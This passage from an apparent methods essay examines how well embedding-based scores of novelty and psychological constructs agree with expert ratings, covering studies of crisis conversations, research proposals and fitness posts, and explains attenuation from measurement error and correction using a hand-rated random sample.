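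In *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) use similar distances to compare whole sectors. They calculate distances between the SciBERT vectors of the methods, tools, datasets and metrics named in 17,783 language-processing papers and 25,305 patents, and conclude that academic work is more novel. They avoid sentence vectors because writing style affects them, and patents and papers differ in style. This sensible precaution should also reduce the effect of text length. But a distance between two technical names still depends on how well SciBERT represents those names, and the biomedical results give little reason to assume that it represents them well.

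### Crisis conversations that counsellors have labelled

Crisis Text Line is a charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. After each conversation, the volunteer records what it was about, such as bullying, grief or self-harm. In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues used these records to test embedding scores for 13 such issues.

Their score splits a conversation into clauses, compares each clause with a phrase typical of the issue, and keeps the highest cosine similarity. It needs no labelled training data. They tested each issue on 600 conversations, half of them about that issue. Averaged across issues, a random conversation about the issue scored higher than a random conversation about something else 82% of the time, with a range of 59% to 95%. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, 82% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 with the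 counsellors' labels.

The vocabulary is mostly everyday language. The conversations can run to dozens of messages, but each vector represents only one clause, which avoids the loss of detail from embedding a long text as one vector. However, taking the highest cosine tends to give longer conversations higher scores, just as it makes long papers split into chunks look less novel.

Low and colleagues also tested how many phrases the score detected out of those that clinicians had judged to be obvious expressions of each issue, a check few other studies attempt. The score detected only 51% when it was given one typical phrase per issue and 100% when it was given many, but its success at ranking conversations was 82% in both cases.

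The 100% is partly a result of the test's design, because the same list of phrases supplied both the score's examples and the test. The 51% is more informative. A score for eating problems could miss "chew and spit" and still rank conversations well, because few conversations contain the phrase. If one age group uses such phrases more than another, the score would understate that group's problems, and the good overall ranking would hide the error.

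### Ratings of research proposals

*Navigating Ideation Space* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to directly compare embedding-based novelty scores with expert ratings. Experts had rated the novelty of 93 AI research proposals from 1 to 10. The basic embedding score is one minus a proposal's cosine similarity to the closest of about 259,000 earlier papers.

The table also gives each method's results on a search test, which measures the share of relevant earlier papers among the first 30 results.

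| Method | Correlation with experts | 95% interval | Search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTER2 | 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.50 | 0.282 |
| E5, a general encoder | 0.29 | 0.09 to 0.46 | 0.252 |
| SciNCL, trained on citations | 0.16 | −0.05 to 0.35 | 0.281 |
| Separate encoders for problem, method and findings | 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.53 | 0.329 |

SciNCL and SPECTER2 are equally good at search, but SciNCL's correlation with the experts is half as large as SPECTER2's. Search results therefore don't seem to be a safe guide to which encoder measures novelty best. However, with only 93 proposals, the intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

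The researchers developed the separate encoders themselves by retraining SPECTER2 on pairs of papers that a language model had classified as related by problem, by method or by findings. The improvement from 0.33 to 0.37 is too small to be reliable on this sample. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which rated the proposals directly without using cosine similarity, reached 0.43.

Liu and colleagues argue that 0.37 is close to the practical maximum because experts agree so little. Agreement between the experts was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and two experts' ratings of the same proposal differed by 1.8 points on average.

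That argument understates how well a good score could do, because the score is compared with the experts' average, which is more reliable than one expert's rating. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.25, the average of three has a reliability of 0.50, and a perfect score would correlate with that average at $\sqrt{0.50}$, or 0.71. With two raters per proposal, the maximum would be 0.63. SPECTER2's correlation of 0.33 is therefore about half the maximum in either case.

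AI proposals resemble the scientific papers that SPECTER2 was trained on, which made the conditions favourable in one respect, but vocabulary still caused errors. One proposal applied "probabilistic opinion pooling", an established way of combining judgements, to question answering. Older papers use the term "linear opinion pooling", and the method encoder failed to connect the two. The closest paper it found was a 2015 study of belief functions, and the proposal got a novelty score of 9.79, while the experts' average was 5.67. The words were common enough that counting word pieces would not have revealed the problem.

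### Ratings of fitness posts

Some psychological scores have done much better. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* scores posts from Keep, a Chinese fitness app, by their position on lines between anchor words. The line for goal specificity runs from words like "look better" to words like "kg" and "calories". Three researchers coded 518 posts for goal specificity and 536 for physical and emotional state. The rank correlations between the scores and the codes were 0.895 and 0.850, respectively.

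The study used its own word vectors, trained on 816 megabytes of text from fitness communities, so the posts were in domain and most of their words were in the model's vocabulary. Posts on the app are short. The constructs were also unusually closely tied to wording, since a post with a specific goal usually contains a number or a unit. By comparison, DSI correlated with creativity ratings at 0.77 at best, and SPECTER2 with novelty ratings at 0.33. The correlation may drop as the construct depends less on which words appear and more on what they mean together.

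Two features of the benchmark probably raise the figures. The three researchers who coded the posts had earlier approved the anchor words, so the scores and the codes both reflect their view of which words express the construct. The posts were also chosen because they contained quantifiable goals or descriptions of physical and emotional states. Many ordinary posts contain neither, and agreement on those is unknown.

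The study tested how well the scores predicted a user's exercise in the following week, separately for short and longer texts. All seven coefficients were less than half as large for short texts (those with fewer than 20 units of usable text, 46% of the data) as for longer ones. For goal commitment, the coefficient was 0.042 for short texts and 0.103 for longer ones. This pattern would be expected if scores based on a few words contain more error, though people who write more may also differ in other ways.

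The goal scores barely improve the prediction of exercise. The model explains 33.6% of the variation in users' weekly exercise with or without them. A user whose commitment score was one standard deviation higher exercised about one minute more in the next week. With 2.6 million observations, even an effect that small is statistically significant.

### Seven axes that mostly agree

The fitness study validated two of its seven constructs against human codes. The validity of the other five depends on the anchor words, and the correlations between the scores suggest that several of them measure much the same thing. Goal commitment and self-efficacy (the belief that one can succeed) come from different psychological theories, but their scores correlate at 0.86. The four scores that make up self-efficacy correlate with one another at 0.79 to 0.96.

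The anchor words probably explain this. The positive ends of these lines are words like "success", "encouragement", "determination" and "vitality", and the negative ends are words like "failure", "ridicule", "retreat" and "fatigue". A generally cheerful post would score high on every line.

Psychologists use factor analysis to check whether supposedly different scales differ, by looking for a small number of hidden dimensions that explain the correlations among many scores. The fitness study reports that a factor model of the four self-efficacy scores fits almost perfectly and takes this as support for four distinct dimensions. But with only four observed scores, a factor model can do little more than test whether a single common factor explains them. The good fit is therefore at least as consistent with one dimension as with four.

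Low and colleagues suggest embedding the words and phrases for a construct and counting the clusters they form, or running a factor analysis on the vectors. Either method could reveal that a list of words for depression mixes sleep problems with hopelessness. Neither can replace an analysis of people's scores, because words cluster when writers use them in similar contexts. "Energetic" and "exhausted" may be close together in the vectors even though few people are both at once.

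Overlapping scores can also produce misleading coefficients. The score for social persuasion, meaning encouragement from others, had a coefficient of +0.003 for later exercise when it was the only self-efficacy score in the model, and −0.231 when the other three were included. The study had predicted a negative sign and suggests that users mention encouragement when they are struggling. That may be true, but the overlap could also explain the change, because this score correlates at 0.96 with one of the others, and coefficients often become large and change sign when predictors are that highly correlated.

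### What a weak link does to a finding

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether novel papers get more citations, the true correlation is 0.30, and the novelty score correlates with true novelty at 0.33. If everything else in the score is random error, the two correlations multiply:

$$0.33 \times 0.30 \approx 0.10$$

This shrinkage is called attenuation. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 requires about 85 papers, and detecting one of 0.10 requires about 780.

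A score with a correlation of 0.33 shares only 11% of its variation with novelty. The other 89% is unlikely to be purely random, since it will include topic, length and writing style. Write $e$ for the correlation between this other part and citations, and assume that the other part is unrelated to novelty. The observed correlation is then

$$0.33 \times r + 0.94 \times e$$

where $r$ is the true correlation between novelty and citations, and 0.94 is $\sqrt{1-0.33^2}$.

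| Correlation of the other part with citations ($e$) | Observed, if the true correlation is 0.30 | Observed, if the true correlation is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random error) | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| −0.1 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| −0.2 | −0.09 | −0.19 |

A modest correlation between the error and the outcome ($e$) can hide a real relationship, reverse it or create a false one. In the DSI study of abstracts, for example, $e$ would be positive if the subjects with high scores also had many citations. When a score correlates with its construct at 0.85, the same $e$ distorts the result less, and a true correlation of 0.30 stays positive (about 0.15) even when $e$ is −0.2.

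Some researchers correct for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by the score's correlation with expert ratings. This works when the error is random, as when dividing 0.10 by 0.33 gives back 0.30. In the second row of the table, however, it would turn 0.29 into an implausible 0.87. The divisor is also uncertain. With SPECTER2's interval of 0.14 to 0.50, the corrected value for an observed correlation of 0.10 could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.71.

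The fitness study used SIMEX, which adds random error to the scores in steps, measures how much the coefficients shrink, and extrapolates back to no error. It estimated that measurement error had reduced the coefficients by 11–15%. That estimate looks too low, because in the standard model of random error, a regression coefficient is multiplied by the square of the correlation between the score and the construct. Even the benchmark correlations of 0.85 and 0.895 imply shrinkage of about 28% and 20%. SIMEX also corrects only for random error.

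Attenuation can also create false differences between groups. Suppose the score correlates with the construct at 0.50 in long texts and 0.25 in short ones, and the construct's true correlation with the outcome is 0.30 in both. The researcher would observe correlations of 0.15 and 0.075, and might conclude that the relationship is twice as strong among people who write more.

Experiments with random assignment are less exposed to these errors, and Doshi and Hauser's effect held up across encoders.

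### Correction with a hand-labelled random sample

Dividing by a validity figure from another study assumes that the errors are random. A researcher can avoid that assumption by having experts rate a random sample of the texts under study and measuring the errors in that sample. Prediction-powered inference is a general version of this approach.

Suppose a researcher has novelty scores for 50,000 ecology abstracts and wants to know whether small teams write more novel papers. The procedure has four steps:

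1. Draw a few hundred abstracts at random from the 50,000. Ecologists rate their novelty from 1 to 10 without seeing the scores or the size of the team.
2. Convert the embedding scores to the same 1-to-10 scale, using the rated abstracts.
3. Calculate the difference between small and large teams from the converted scores of all 50,000 abstracts. Say it is 0.4 points in favour of small teams.
4. In the rated abstracts, subtract each converted score from its rating and compare the two groups. If the ratings are on average 0.2 points lower than the scores for small teams and 0.1 points higher for large ones, the score favours small teams by 0.3 points. The corrected difference is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

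The correction works whatever caused the errors, whether length, topic or formatting, so the researcher doesn't have to identify the cause. This is possible because the rated abstracts are selected at random, which makes their errors typical of those in the rest. The fitness study's coded posts couldn't be used this way because the researchers chose them for their content.

The price is precision. Let $n$ be the number of rated texts, $N$ the number of scored texts, and $\rho$ the correlation between score and rating. For an average, the variance of the corrected estimate is proportional to

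$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}$$

With a weak score, the first term dominates, and the estimate is nearly as uncertain as one based on the rated texts alone. The table shows how many ratings alone would give the same precision as 300 ratings combined with 50,000 scores.

| Correlation between score and rating | Equivalent number of ratings |
|---|---|
| 0.33 | 336 |
| 0.50 | 399 |
| 0.77 | 731 |
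| 0.85 | 1,064 |

A score as weak as SPECTER2's on research proposals adds the equivalent of only 36 ratings, even when it covers 50,000 abstracts. That is so little that the researcher might as well report the ratings alone. A score that correlates at 0.85 more than triples the value of the experts' work.

Ratings take a lot of expert time. If three ecologists each spend four minutes on each of 300 abstracts, the work takes 60 hours. Constructs on which experts disagree, such as novelty, need more raters or more texts, and small effects need far more texts. To detect a shift of 0.176 standard deviations between two groups and two periods, as in the study of information systems journals, a researcher would need ratings for about 4,000 articles, nearly a third of those in the study, even if the ratings contained no error.

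The sample also has to cover every group and period in the comparison. Ratings of abstracts from 2020 can't correct scores for 2025 if the errors changed in between. If one group is rare, the researcher can rate more of its texts, provided the analysis weights them back to their true share.

The corrected result can only be as valid as the ratings. If ecologists favour their own subfield, the correction will carry that preference into the estimate. Random disagreement among raters only makes the estimate less precise when novelty is the outcome. But if novelty is used to predict something else, such as citations, the disagreement weakens the estimated relationship, as random error in the score does. Having at least two people rate each text lets the researcher estimate this weakening and correct for it.
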